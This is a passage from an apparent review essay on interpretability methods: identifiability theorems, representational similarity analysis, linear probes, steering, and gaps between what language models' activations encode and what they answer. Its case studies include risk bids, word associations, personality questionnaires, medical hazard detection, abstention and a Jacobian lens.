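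A probe result from one network can therefore fail to hold for a second network, even one trained to imitate the first. The students that matched logits were also closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so this experiment shows only that equally accurate networks can have different representations, which is a weaker result than the theorem allows. The representations had only ten dimensions, and nobody has reported the same experiment with language models.

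### Hidden layers and elephants

These theorems cover only the final hidden state, one step from the output. Earlier layers have more freedom, because later layers can compensate for changes in them. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes this freedom completely for a two-layer linear network. The network computes ŷ = W₂W₁x, with hidden representation h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden representation to Qh but leaves the output the same. The hidden layer can also carry information that is irrelevant to the task, as long as W₂ cancels it.

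In one demonstration, the network had to link items to their places in a hierarchy. The researchers found weights that solved the task perfectly while the hidden representations of the items, when plotted, formed the shape of an elephant. The table of similarities between items showed no trace of the hierarchy. For solutions with the smallest possible weights, however, the training data fully determine the similarity table, and the hidden representations can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

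Braun and colleagues then simulated random walks through the set of perfect solutions. A linear decoder trained on the starting representation quickly became inaccurate, although the network's output on the task did not change. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) was also unreliable for the unconstrained solutions. The correlation between two networks' similarity tables fluctuated unpredictably, whether the networks computed the same function or different ones. How well linear regression predicted one network's hidden representation from another's depended mainly on how constrained the two solutions were, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function.

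Nonlinear networks can also behave alike with different activations. The researchers changed the hidden activations of a network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classified handwritten digits until its activations for 1,024 images together resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same digit for every training image. This change preserves only the predicted digit, but others, such as duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, preserve the output exactly.

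Real networks presumably don't have such arbitrary representations, so something must favour more orderly ones. Braun and colleagues tested three candidates in linear networks: accuracy on new data, robustness to noise in the inputs, and robustness to noise in the weights. Only the last forces the representation to reflect the task, because noise in the weights makes the expected error grow with the squared size of the hidden activations and of the output weights. Training methods that keep weights small may have a similar effect. The analysis shows which solutions exist, but not which of them training will find.

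### What training tends to produce

There is some evidence that ordinary training uses only a small part of this freedom. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in a plane, with up to twenty random starts for each of five widths. Wider networks had output distributions (by the stricter distance) and final representations that were more alike across starts. The representations had only two dimensions, so it is uncertain whether the trend extends to language models.

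*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to intermediate layers. If the later part of a network neither stretches nor compresses distances much, the intermediate representations of two ideally trained copies must match up to a rotation or reflection and a limited error. This condition is difficult to check in a real network. The paper also separates two claims: that training produces the same representation every time, and that this representation matches some real quantity behind the data. For example, ten retrained models could share a direction that does not measure risk.

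Transformers trained from different random starts can represent the same information along different directions. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three one-layer transformers to predict the next state of a simple random process. Their weights had almost nothing in common. Each model's 64-dimensional hidden state contained a three-dimensional subspace that was enough to do the task, and removing it reduced accuracy to chance. These subspaces were nearly at right angles between models, so a direction copied from one model would not match the corresponding direction in another. After a suitable linear transformation, however, the activations in these subspaces correlated at about 0.99 between models.

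Three other transformers learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. A network can do this by representing numbers as angles on a circle and rotating them, and 26 different speeds of rotation will work. All three models learned this method, but with different sets of speeds. This is a problem for the hypothesis in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) that transformers of the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. Rotating the axes can't turn one speed into another, although parts of the hidden state outside the subspaces that Schiffman extracted might still match.

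Differences in activations can also persist through long training on identical data. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, started pairs of small image networks from the same weights, taught them two groups of digits in opposite orders, and then trained both on all ten digits. After 50,000 further updates, their accuracies differed by only 0.18 percentage points on average, but a measure of representational difference (zero for identical geometry) was still 0.19. In a larger set of pairs, examined after 10,000 updates, linear probes trained on plenty of examples identified the digits almost equally well in both networks, so both contained the information needed for the task even though they arranged it differently.

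### Similarity depends on the task

"Behaving alike" can mean agreeing on a few coarse questions or on many detailed ones. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use this to put the two kinds of similarity on one scale. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two networks' representations of an input X, and let Y be the answer to some task. The representations are functionally similar for Y if neither adds any information about Y once we know the other:

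I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

Two networks are functionally similar on a task if each contains all the information the other does about the answer Y, and representationally similar if the same is true of the input X. Similarity on one task guarantees similarity on any other task whose answers follow from the first task's answers. Reconstructing the whole input is the most detailed task, so representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task that depends only on the input. Functional similarity on a task doesn't guarantee representational similarity, because two networks can keep the same information about Y and discard different information about everything else.

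The study tested this on 58 image models, in part by "stitching", which feeds one network's hidden representation into the later layers of another through a small trained connection. On images with 100 detailed classes grouped into 20 broad ones, pairs of representations were almost always more similar for the broad classes than for the detailed ones. The study included no transformers.

Braun and colleagues found that networks with similar representations can compute different functions. This seems to contradict Almudévar and Ortega's result, but only because the two groups use "function" differently. Braun and colleagues meant what a network outputs, which depends on its output weights, so two networks with identical hidden states can give opposite answers if those weights differ. Almudévar and Ortega meant what a suitable decoder could extract from the hidden layer.

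The ordering gives behavioural studies a reason to ask detailed questions. "Which gamble do you prefer?" has two possible answers, and many different internal quantities could produce the same answer. Asking for the highest price the model would pay for each gamble would rule out more of those quantities.

### Cautious bids in the St. Petersburg game

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 language models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. In this game, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player receives 2ⁿ dollars if the first heads comes on toss n. Each possible toss adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 dollar to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, yet people will pay only a small amount to play. The models seemed to share this caution. At a temperature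 of 0.7, 26 of the 28 gave finite bids, and the median was 10 dollars.

The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces its expected value to 21 dollars. A cautious person should offer no more than before, because the largest prizes are gone. But 26 of the 28 models bid in line with the expected value, so many of them must have offered more for the worse game. No single way of valuing the prizes would explain both bids. The models may calculate the expected value when it is finite and otherwise give a number that sounds reasonable.

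Other changes to the game also produced patterns unlike those in earlier research on people. When the models had 10,000 dollars to spend on 100 rounds, about half bid exactly 100 dollars a round, the most they could afford. When the models were assigned occupations with low, middle and high incomes, only six raised their bids steadily with income. Telling the models to imagine being human raised the number of human-like response patterns from 13 to 27 out of 112 at a temperature of 0, and left most patterns unchanged.

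Huang and colleagues describe this as a difference in mechanism, but they inferred it from further answers and say that they did not identify its internal source. Their comparison with people also relies on earlier research, since no human participants answered the same prompts. The study is still a good example of similar answers that apparently come from different processes. It also shows that testing more behaviour can sometimes reveal the difference, because the people and the models agreed on only one version of the game. By contrast, almost no practical number of sampled answers would reveal the difference between the four-token models at r = 10.

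### Reading one particular model

Identifiability theorems describe what remains uncertain when we know only a model's behaviour. With an open-weight model, we also have the hidden states. We could tell the four-token models apart by comparing the hidden states for the "cat" and "car" prompts, which point in opposite directions in the original model and are at right angles in the swapped one.

The same applies to the gambling study. More choices of the same kind may not show whether Gemma-2-9B computes a value for each gamble or only compares percentages. Recording the model's hidden states and intervening on them can, because the two accounts predict different states and different effects from the interventions. Researchers still need judgement, since they can make almost any account fit the activations if they allow an arbitrarily complicated translation between the two.

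Schiffman also examined how six language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, choose between singular and plural verbs. The models mostly choose correctly, but how many dimensions of the hidden state they use can't be determined from their choices alone. In each model, Schiffman found a single direction that tracked the preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was". Removing it made agreement worse, and reversing it reversed the preference. Schiffman had to locate this direction separately in each model before comparing them.

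## How closely does similarity in behaviour match similarity in activations?

We don't know in advance which numbers in a model's hidden states correspond to which words in its answers, or which directions in one model correspond to which directions in another. Neuroscientists faced the same problem when they compared brain scans with computational models. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed comparing the similarities within each set of measurements instead of the measurements themselves.

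### Two tables and one correlation

Suppose we want to compare a model's answers about four words (apple, pear, hammer and nail) with its hidden states for the same words. Four words make six pairs. We compute how similar each pair is according to the answers, then how similar it is according to the hidden states. With invented numbers, the two tables might contain these values:

| Pair | Similarity in answers | Similarity in hidden states |
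|---|---|---|
| apple, pear | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| hammer, nail | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| pear, hammer | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| apple, hammer | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| apple, nail | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| pear, nail | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The analysis gives a correlation of 0.84 between the two columns. Rotating all the hidden states wouldn't change this correlation, because rotation preserves the angles between them.

Most of the agreement comes from the two pairs of related words. Among the four pairs that combine a fruit with a tool, the correlation is only 0.28. So a high correlation can mean that two tables match on broad categories and little else.

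In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) recommend correlating the ranks of the similarities instead of their values, since there is usually no reason to expect a straight-line relationship. In our example this gives a correlation of 0.83. The choice matters more when a few pairs have extreme values.

Two networks can compute the same thing even when the correlation between them is low. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes small networks trained to output two features of their input, some simple and some complex. Two networks that both computed a complex feature looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple ones. RSA gives more weight to whatever makes the activations vary most, which may not be what the networks have in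 common.

Conversely, networks can have similar tables and behave differently. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared the similarities among 21 emotions in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B. The two models' tables correlated at 0.81, but on one measure of compliance Qwen scored 0.80 and Llama 0.20. A model's table of emotions may be unrelated to how readily it complies. RSA can tell us about a behaviour only if the table covers the items that the behaviour is about.

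### Word associations in eight models

Schiekiera and colleagues met that condition by building both tables from the same words and the same model. They tested eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including the Gemma model from the gambling study, on 5,000 common English nouns. They ran more than 17.5 million trials, about 12.5 million of them forced choices.

In the forced-choice task, each prompt gives the model a cue word and 16 other nouns, and the model picks the two most closely related to the cue. The 16 nouns change with each prompt, so after 313 prompts the model has seen each of the other 4,999 nouns once with that cue. In the free-association task, the model sees only the cue and writes five associated words. The researchers repeated this 126 times per cue with random sampling, so both tasks gave a little over 600 responses per cue.

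They recorded the responses in a table with one row per cue and one column per response word, and gave less weight to words that a model produces for almost any cue. The similarity of two cues is the cosine of the angle between their rows. "Dog" and "cat" therefore count as similar if the model gives the same responses to both, even if it never responds to "dog" with "cat".

A noun's hidden state depends on the surrounding text, so Schiekiera and colleagues extracted it in four ways at every layer after the initial embedding lookup. One was an average over 50 sentences from the web. The other three used the question "What is the meaning of the word…?" and the instructions for each of the two tasks, without the list of candidates.

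They also subtracted the average hidden state of all the words before computing cosines, a step called mean-centring. Hidden states tend to point in roughly the same direction, which can hide the differences between words. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the average is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

The researchers compared each model's hidden-state table with five others. Two came from the model's own behaviour, one from FastText, which assigns every word a fixed vector learned from web text, and one from BERT, an older and smaller transformer. The fifth, called the consensus, averaged the hidden-state similarities of the seven other models. The correlations below are means over all models, layers and extraction methods.

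| Source of the second table | Mean correlation with the model's hidden states |
|---|---|
| Consensus of the other models | 0.74 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

A correlation of 0.43 means the two tables share about 18 per cent of their variance. Across models and extraction methods, the forced-choice correlation averaged over layers ranged from 0.08 (Qwen2.5-7B, web sentences) to 0.55 (Gemma, forced-choice instructions). The correlation was higher for common nouns than for rarer ones.

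The agreement was weaker for close neighbours. On average, only one of a word's five nearest neighbours according to forced choice was also among its five nearest in the hidden states. With 200 neighbours, the overlap was 29 per cent, compared with 4 per cent expected by chance. Forced choice therefore predicts neighbours in the hidden states well above chance, but it is a poor guide to a word's closest neighbours.

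The best-matching layer depended on how the researchers extracted the hidden states. With the three prompts that focus on the word itself, forced choice agreed best with layers about 30 per cent of the way through the network, compared with about 72 per cent for web sentences. Averaging over sentences mixes different senses and topics, which may explain some of this difference. The study doesn't identify one layer at which a model stores its word similarities.

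### Why free association does worse

Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the weakness of free association mainly to sparse data. Over 126 runs, a model gave on average only 22 different words for each cue, out of roughly 18,600 it used across all cues. Most pairs of cues therefore share few or no responses. Pairs that share none have a similarity of exactly zero, whether the cues are distantly related or unrelated.

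The forced-choice table is much denser. Each candidate appears only once per cue, so every choice adds a new word, and each cue has about 610 different responses from a set of only 5,000. Even two rows filled in at random would share about 74 responses. The table can therefore show small differences in similarity even among words that are not close.

Some direct evidence supports this explanation. When the researchers compressed the free-association table to a few hundred dimensions, so that response words used in similar ways counted as partly the same, its agreement with the hidden states improved. The same compression made little difference to forced choice. But sparsity may not account for the whole gap, because the tasks also differ in whether the model has to pick related words, as in forced choice, or give the first words that come to mind, as in free association.

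### How much of the match is specific to one model?

A model's forced choices might agree with its hidden states only because all language models organise nouns in much the same way. To test this, Schiekiera and colleagues fitted a regression to pairs from 4,000 of the words, then used it to predict hidden-state similarities between the 1,000 words they had held out. With FastText, BERT and the consensus as predictors, the regression had an R² of 0.569. Adding the model's own forced choices raised R² by 0.022 on average, and adding its free associations raised it by 0.002.

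So forced choices contain information about the particular model, but little that the other models' hidden states don't already provide. Averaging several open models would probably reveal more about how a closed model arranges common nouns than asking the closed model 1.5 million questions. The gain also varied considerably around its average. For Gemma with web sentences, forced choice and free association raised R² by as much as 0.159. Without mean-centring, the average gain from forced choice fell to 0.004.

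The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise which of the eight models had produced a word's pattern of behavioural similarities. It was right 99.96 per cent of the time for forced choice and 58.7 per cent for free association, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The models' forced choices are therefore highly distinctive. This is compatible with the small gain, because what distinguishes them need not be related to how the hidden states arrange word meanings. A tendency to pick words near the start of the list, for instance, could identify a model without helping to predict its hidden-state similarities.

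### Questionnaires answered in character

Personality questionnaires allow a similar comparison of a more complicated structure. People's scores on different scales are correlated. For example, lonelier people tend to be less satisfied with their lives. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) reports that when models are given a person's answers to one personality questionnaire and asked to predict that person's answers to others, their predictions reproduce these correlations and exaggerate them. It calls this evidence of a "coherent and internally amplified representation", although the evidence consists only of the models' answers.

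*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) looked for such a representation in the activations. The data came from 272 Taiwanese university students, who answered seven questionnaires that together measure 16 traits, such as empathic concern, loneliness and life satisfaction. Each prompt gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to answer items from the other six as that student would. The researchers repeated this with each of the seven questionnaires as the one provided. They tested 14 variants of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to continue text, and half were instruct models, trained further to follow instructions.

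They then compared the correlations in the models' answers with those among the students. When a model's correlations are plotted against the human ones, a slope of 1 means that both vary by the same amount. At a slope of 1.5, two human correlations that differ by 0.2 differ by 0.3 in the model. Small models had slopes below 1, and most larger ones had slopes above 1. The highest was 1.53, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen Instruct.

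Noise in human answers weakens the correlations among them, which could explain some of this exaggeration. When Hsu and colleagues corrected for noise across the seven questionnaires, the slopes of models with at least 7 billion parameters were still 1.19 to 1.39. The same correction across the 16 traits reduced them to between 0.62 and 0.92. The questionnaire result is probably more reliable, because five of the traits have only two items each, which makes their noise hard to estimate.

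The researchers computed a direction for each trait from the model's activations. They wrote prompts describing imaginary people, some with the highest possible score on the trait and some with the lowest, and filled in the remaining answers at random. The model then answered 20 open-ended questions in character, such as how it spends a weekend. The trait's direction is the difference between the model's average activations in the high and low cases.

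The 16 directions form 120 pairs. Hsu and colleagues correlated the cosines of these pairs with the students' trait correlations. This is RSA with human data as the second table. They used a Mantel test, which shuffles the trait labels thousands of times to find how large a correlation would arise by chance.

The correlation between similarity in behaviour and similarity in activations (Mantel r) was 0.66 for Qwen 14B Instruct, 0.42 for Qwen 7B Instruct and 0.37 for Llama 8B Instruct. It was near zero in the smaller models and never exceeded 0.14 in the base models. Similar wording of the questionnaire items explained almost none of the agreement. The highest values are partly due to choosing the layer after seeing the results. At a fixed 60 per cent of the network's depth, the correlation for Qwen 14B Instruct was 0.51.

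### Readout attenuation

The direction experiment uses imaginary people and open-ended questions, so it doesn't examine the activations from which the model answers the questionnaires. To study those activations, Hsu and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token before the answer. The probes predicted the students' scores on questionnaires that were not in the prompt. Hsu and colleagues then computed correlations among the predicted scores and compared their slope with the slope from the model's own answers.

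| Model | Direction geometry (Mantel r) | Probe slope | Behavioural slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B Instruct | 0.66 | 1.77 | 1.53 |
| Qwen 14B Base | 0.13 | 1.70 | 1.28 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 0.37 | 1.70 | 1.35 |
| Llama 8B Base | −0.06 | 1.63 | 1.00 |

Across the nine models with probes, probe slopes ranged only from 1.38 to 1.77, while behavioural slopes ranged from 0.52 to 1.53. Hsu and colleagues call the gap between a model's two slopes readout attenuation, which was 0.95 in the smallest Qwen Instruct model and 0.24 in the largest. The larger gap does not necessarily mean that small models contain the exaggerated structure and lose it when producing an answer.

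A synthetic control makes this conclusion doubtful. The researchers generated artificial activations from the students' correlations, which made the correct slope 1, and then added noise. The same kind of probe exaggerated the slope, giving 1.03 to 1.11 with little noise and 1.39 to 1.56 with a lot. For example, if a probe can detect only life satisfaction in the activations, it will use that to predict both loneliness and peace of mind. The two sets of predictions will be perfectly negatively correlated, although the traits themselves are not.

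Hsu and colleagues estimated this inflation for each model and subtracted it. The remaining excess ranged from −0.09 to 0.66, so in at least one model the artefact could account for all of the apparent exaggeration. The corrections are approximate because they had to take their noise estimates from the direction experiment. The corrected values still correlated with the behavioural slopes at 0.88.

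The gap also depends on format, because the models answer in whole numbers while the probes predict fractions. When the researchers rounded the probes' predictions, the mean slope fell from 1.60 to 0.71, which is below the behavioural mean of 1.01. The gap almost disappeared in the small models, where it had been largest. Readout attenuation is therefore best understood as a difference between two measurements, and has not yet been shown to happen inside the network.

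The probes depend on information about individual students. When the researchers shuffled the activations among students, the slope for Llama 8B Instruct fell from 1.70 to 0.25. But the probes could predict a student's loneliness from the questionnaire answers in the prompt even if the model had inferred nothing about loneliness, just as a probe could predict a gamble's height on the map from the percentages in the prompt.

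The base models most clearly show human-like behaviour without the measured geometry. Llama 8B Base had a behavioural slope of 1.00, the human value, and Qwen 14B Base exaggerated the correlations. Both models' patterns of correlations were fairly close to the students', though less close than two halves of the student sample were to each other. Yet the models' trait directions had almost no human-like arrangement. Across all 14 variants, models with more human-like geometry tended to have steeper behavioural slopes (r = 0.68). The relationship was strong among the seven instruct models (r = 0.90) and weak among the seven base models (r = 0.17), but these groups are small and come from only two families.

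One explanation is that base models produce the same correlations through a different mechanism. Another is that the measurement doesn't suit them, because the directions come from text that the model writes in character, and a base model may not stay in character long enough to yield a reliable direction.

Hsu and colleagues also steered Llama 8B Instruct, adding a direction for one trait and recording how the answers about every other trait changed. With directions taken from regression weights, the table of changes correlated with the human correlations at 0.28 (p = 0.009), after they removed effects general to a whole row or column. With directions built from the high and low prompts, as in the geometry experiment, the correlation was 0.14 (p = 0.216), which could easily be chance. A further run on the same model gave weaker results. The researchers treat all these results as exploratory.

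### How a fitted mapping can favour the wrong model

RSA compares two tables as they are, whereas a probe may predict well only because its fitted mapping is flexible. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) measured how often this flexibility leads to the wrong conclusion. It used 20 vision models and a large set of human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out.

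Researchers usually fit a matrix of weights to each model's representation so that its similarities predict the human choices as well as possible, then prefer the model that predicts best. With a full matrix, several models came close to the highest accuracy that the noise in human choices allows, and none was significantly better than all the rest. Nobody knows which of these models, if any, represents pictures as people do, so we can't use the human data to test whether the procedure works.

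Avitan and Golan therefore replaced the human participants with one of the fitted models. They generated artificial choices from it, with as much randomness as human choices have, and fitted all 20 models to these choices from scratch. If the procedure is sound, the model that generated the choices should fit them best. It did so less than 20 per cent of the time with a few thousand choices, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80 per cent of the time even with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic. In particular, a version of OpenAI's CLIP often fitted best when another model had generated the choices.

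A model can predict choices generated from its own fitted representations less accurately than another model does. Suppose that people judge similarity mostly by size, and that model A represents mainly colour while model B represents mainly size. Fitting can amplify the little information about size in A until A matches people well. If we then generate choices from this fitted version of A, the original A has to learn the same large adjustment again from noisy choices. B needs only a small adjustment, so it may predict the choices better. This fits Avitan and Golan's finding that models were harder to identify if fitting had changed their similarities a lot, or if their fitted representations varied along many dimensions. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights didn't help.

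Less flexible mappings made the right model easier to identify but predicted human choices less accurately. A researcher who chooses the most accurate mapping will therefore tend to choose the one that is worst at telling models apart. Avitan and Golan suggest testing on items on which the candidate models disagree, and running simulations like theirs beforehand.

With language models, we usually know which network produced the answers, but not which layer or internal quantity was responsible. Researchers can make the same error here if they fit a flexible probe to each candidate and pick the best. The word-association study is less prone to this because its main correlations involve no fitting and its regression has only five predictors. Hsu and colleagues' probes, by contrast, fit thousands of weights to data from 272 students. Cross-validation checks that such a probe works for new students,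 but in Avitan and Golan's simulations the wrong model often scored best on held-out data too.

### What correlation leaves undecided

Schiekiera and colleagues say that even strong alignment does not "establish that particular hidden-state features cause the observed behavior". The behavioural and hidden-state similarity tables can agree because the model uses the hidden states to choose words, or because both tables reflect patterns in the training text. As a next step, the researchers suggest changing or removing particular activations and checking whether the table of forced choices shifts in the predicted way.

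Hsu and colleagues separate three findings: that a probe can decode a trait, that trait directions have a human-like arrangement, and that steering changes the answers. They write that their results "do not identify a causal path from the measured directions to cross-persona answers". They also leave open whether base and instruct models reach their answers by different causal pathways.

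## What do activations hold that a model's answers do not show?

A probe can sometimes read the correct answer to a task from a model's hidden states even when the model gives a wrong one. Researchers call this a knowledge–action gap. The readout attenuation in Hsu and colleagues' study was a similar gap, and part of it came from how they measured it. Researchers should check whether measurement also accounts for part of larger gaps.

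### Missed medical hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 messages about patients and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action, such as an overdose or a dangerous combination of drugs. Physicians had judged 144 of the messages hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct flagged 65 of these, or 45.1 per cent. The researchers then trained linear probes on the model's hidden states, averaged over the tokens of the prompt. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 98.2 per cent. They subtracted the 45.1 per cent from this figure and reported a 53-point gap "between what the model knows and what it does".

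The probe's AUROC and the model's sensitivity of 45.1 per cent measure different things. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazardous message higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Sensitivity is the share of hazardous messages that the model flagged, which depends on its threshold for flagging. A model could rank all 400 messages perfectly and still have a sensitivity of 45 per cent if it flagged only those it ranked highest. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96 per cent of the messages correctly and the model 70 per cent. A high threshold for flagging can't fully explain this gap, because the model also flagged 40 harmless messages.

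The model probably detected more hazards than these figures suggest. A program marked a hazard as detected only if the answer contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call your doctor". But the prompt said that a care coordinator had shared the message, so the model often recommended contacting the patient's healthcare provider, which didn't count. With a refined list, sensitivity rose to 72.9 per cent, so about half of the supposed misses were detections worded differently.

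The probe's score may also be inflated. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient encounters. A classifier using only the source of each message would have an AUROC of about 83 per cent. The probes also reached 96 per cent at the first layer, before the network had done much processing, so much of what they detected may be word choice.

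Basu and colleagues tried four ways of using the decodable information to improve answers. The table gives the results for a strong setting of each.

| Method | Misses corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Setting medical concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Sparse-feature steering, layer 14 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

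Steerling-8B, a different model, is built to route its computation through 33,732 named concepts. Changing random concepts worked about as well as changing hazard-related ones. For Qwen, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. Fixing the top 20 at the levels typical of detected hazards changed no outcome, even at double strength. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated. But fixing random features also changed nothing, so the intervention may have been too weak to test whether the model uses the hazard features. The autoencoder was also trained on only 400 messages.

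For the last two methods, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for missed hazards from the average for detected ones, and added the resulting direction while the model ran. They call the layer-22 version activation patching, but it is steering in the sense used here. At layer 23, the strongest setting corrected 24 per cent of the misses and lost 6 per cent of the correct detections. At a tenth of that strength, steering did no better than a random direction, but at half strength it clearly beat one. The researchers ran out of computing time before running the random control at full strength.

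About half of the "missed" group were detections worded differently, so this direction may partly encode phrasing. Basu and colleagues argue that the phrase list doesn't bias the comparison because they applied it to both steered and unsteered answers, but steering that only changed "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor" would still have counted as a correction.

### Questions that have no answer

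Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows a similar gap on questions that nobody can answer, such as predictions about the future or matters of taste. A linear probe at layer 15 distinguishes these from answerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind) of 97.4 per cent. Yet the model abstains on only 24.4 per cent of the unanswerable questions and on 27.4 per cent of the answerable ones, so whether it abstains is barely related to whether the question can be answered. The abstention rates rely on a small language model's judgements of the responses, only 15 of which were checked by hand. Abstaining on an answerable trivia question can also be right, if the model doesn't know the answer.

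A gap like this could arise because the probe detects the style of hypothetical questions, or words such as "overdose", even though the model has drawn no conclusion from them. Alternatively, the model may represent that a question has no answer, but no later layer uses this information to produce the response. Or later layers may use it, but a stronger process may override it, such as a tendency, learned in training, to give users some answer.

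These explanations predict different results. If the probe learned the distinction from the wording of the questions, a classifier that sees only word counts should do about as well, and the probe should fail on questions written in another style. If the model has the information but doesn't use it, removing the probe's direction from the activations should leave the model's abstentions unchanged. If another process overrides the information, weakening that process should make the model's answers agree more with the probe. An easy first attempt would be a prompt that explicitly permits "I don't know".

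The existing evidence is only suggestive. In Llama, the unanswerable questions that the model answered lay slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end of the direction than those it abstained on. If the model used this direction to decide when to abstain, we would expect the reverse. In Qwen, the steering direction at layer 23 had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction that separates hazardous from harmless messages, so the limited success of steering doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe found.

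Asking the model directly whether a question has an answer would also help. If it replies that the question has no answer, but answers it elsewhere, it can report this information but doesn't act on it. A model can also act on information it doesn't report, and researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have found examples.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues proposed that a model can report on a small part of its activations and use it for flexible reasoning, while much of its other processing bypasses this part. They located this small part with a method called the Jacobian lens, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

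An older method, the logit lens, takes the hidden state from a middle layer and converts it directly into token scores, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. This works poorly in early layers, because later layers change how the model encodes information. The Jacobian lens estimates that change in three steps:

1. Take the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, and compute how a tiny change in each of its entries would alter each entry of the final hidden state at position t and at every later position t′. The resulting table of effects is a Jacobian matrix.
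2. Average these matrices over all pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. The result is a single matrix per layer, J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.
3. To read a hidden state h, multiply it by J_ℓ and pass the result through the model's usual output stage, softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)). Here W_U contains the output vectors of all tokens, and norm is the model's usual rescaling.

For example, suppose hidden states have two entries, the output vector for "spider" is (0, 1), and the hidden state at a middle layer is (3, 0). Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. If later layers typically add a copy of the first entry to the second, the Jacobian lens first turns (3, 0) into (3, 3) and gives "spider" a score of 3.

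Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate what a concept generally disposes the model to say from how the model uses the concept in a particular prompt. If the prompt asks how many legs a spider has, nudging the activations towards the concept of a spider would mostly make "8" more likely. The effect that remains after averaging over a thousand unrelated prompts should be a greater chance of the model saying "spider" at some point.

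The method gives one direction, or lens vector, for each token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so unrestricted mixtures of lens vectors could reproduce any hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit each mixture to a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, all with positive weights. They call the set of these mixtures the J-space, and it accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in hidden states.

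The word "workspace" comes from a neuroscientific theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities between the brain's workspace and the model's. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and their experiments on report and reasoning don't depend on the answer.

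### Report, deliberate control and reasoning

When researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. They measured how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors the hidden states contained, swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The model then named rugby. This result is partly expected, because the lens consists of directions that make particular words more likely.

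For a stronger test, the researchers built concept directions without the lens. They took the average activation when the model was about to discuss a concept and subtracted the average for other concepts. They then split the result into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. They scaled both parts to the same size and used each to swap one concept for another.

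They ran a similar test on reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. "Spider" appeared in the lens at middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The researchers then fitted a separate direction for each unspoken concept and split it as before.

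| Swap along | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For naming, the table shows how often the new item entered the model's five most likely answers, and for two-step questions, how often the new answer became the most likely one. The last row suggests that even the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

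These results may help explain why a probe can detect a concept accurately even when steering along the probe's direction has little effect. Most of a direction fitted to predict a concept may consist of components that later layers don't use for the answer. Whether this applies to the hazard probes is unknown, since Basu and colleagues studied a different model and didn't split their directions in this way.

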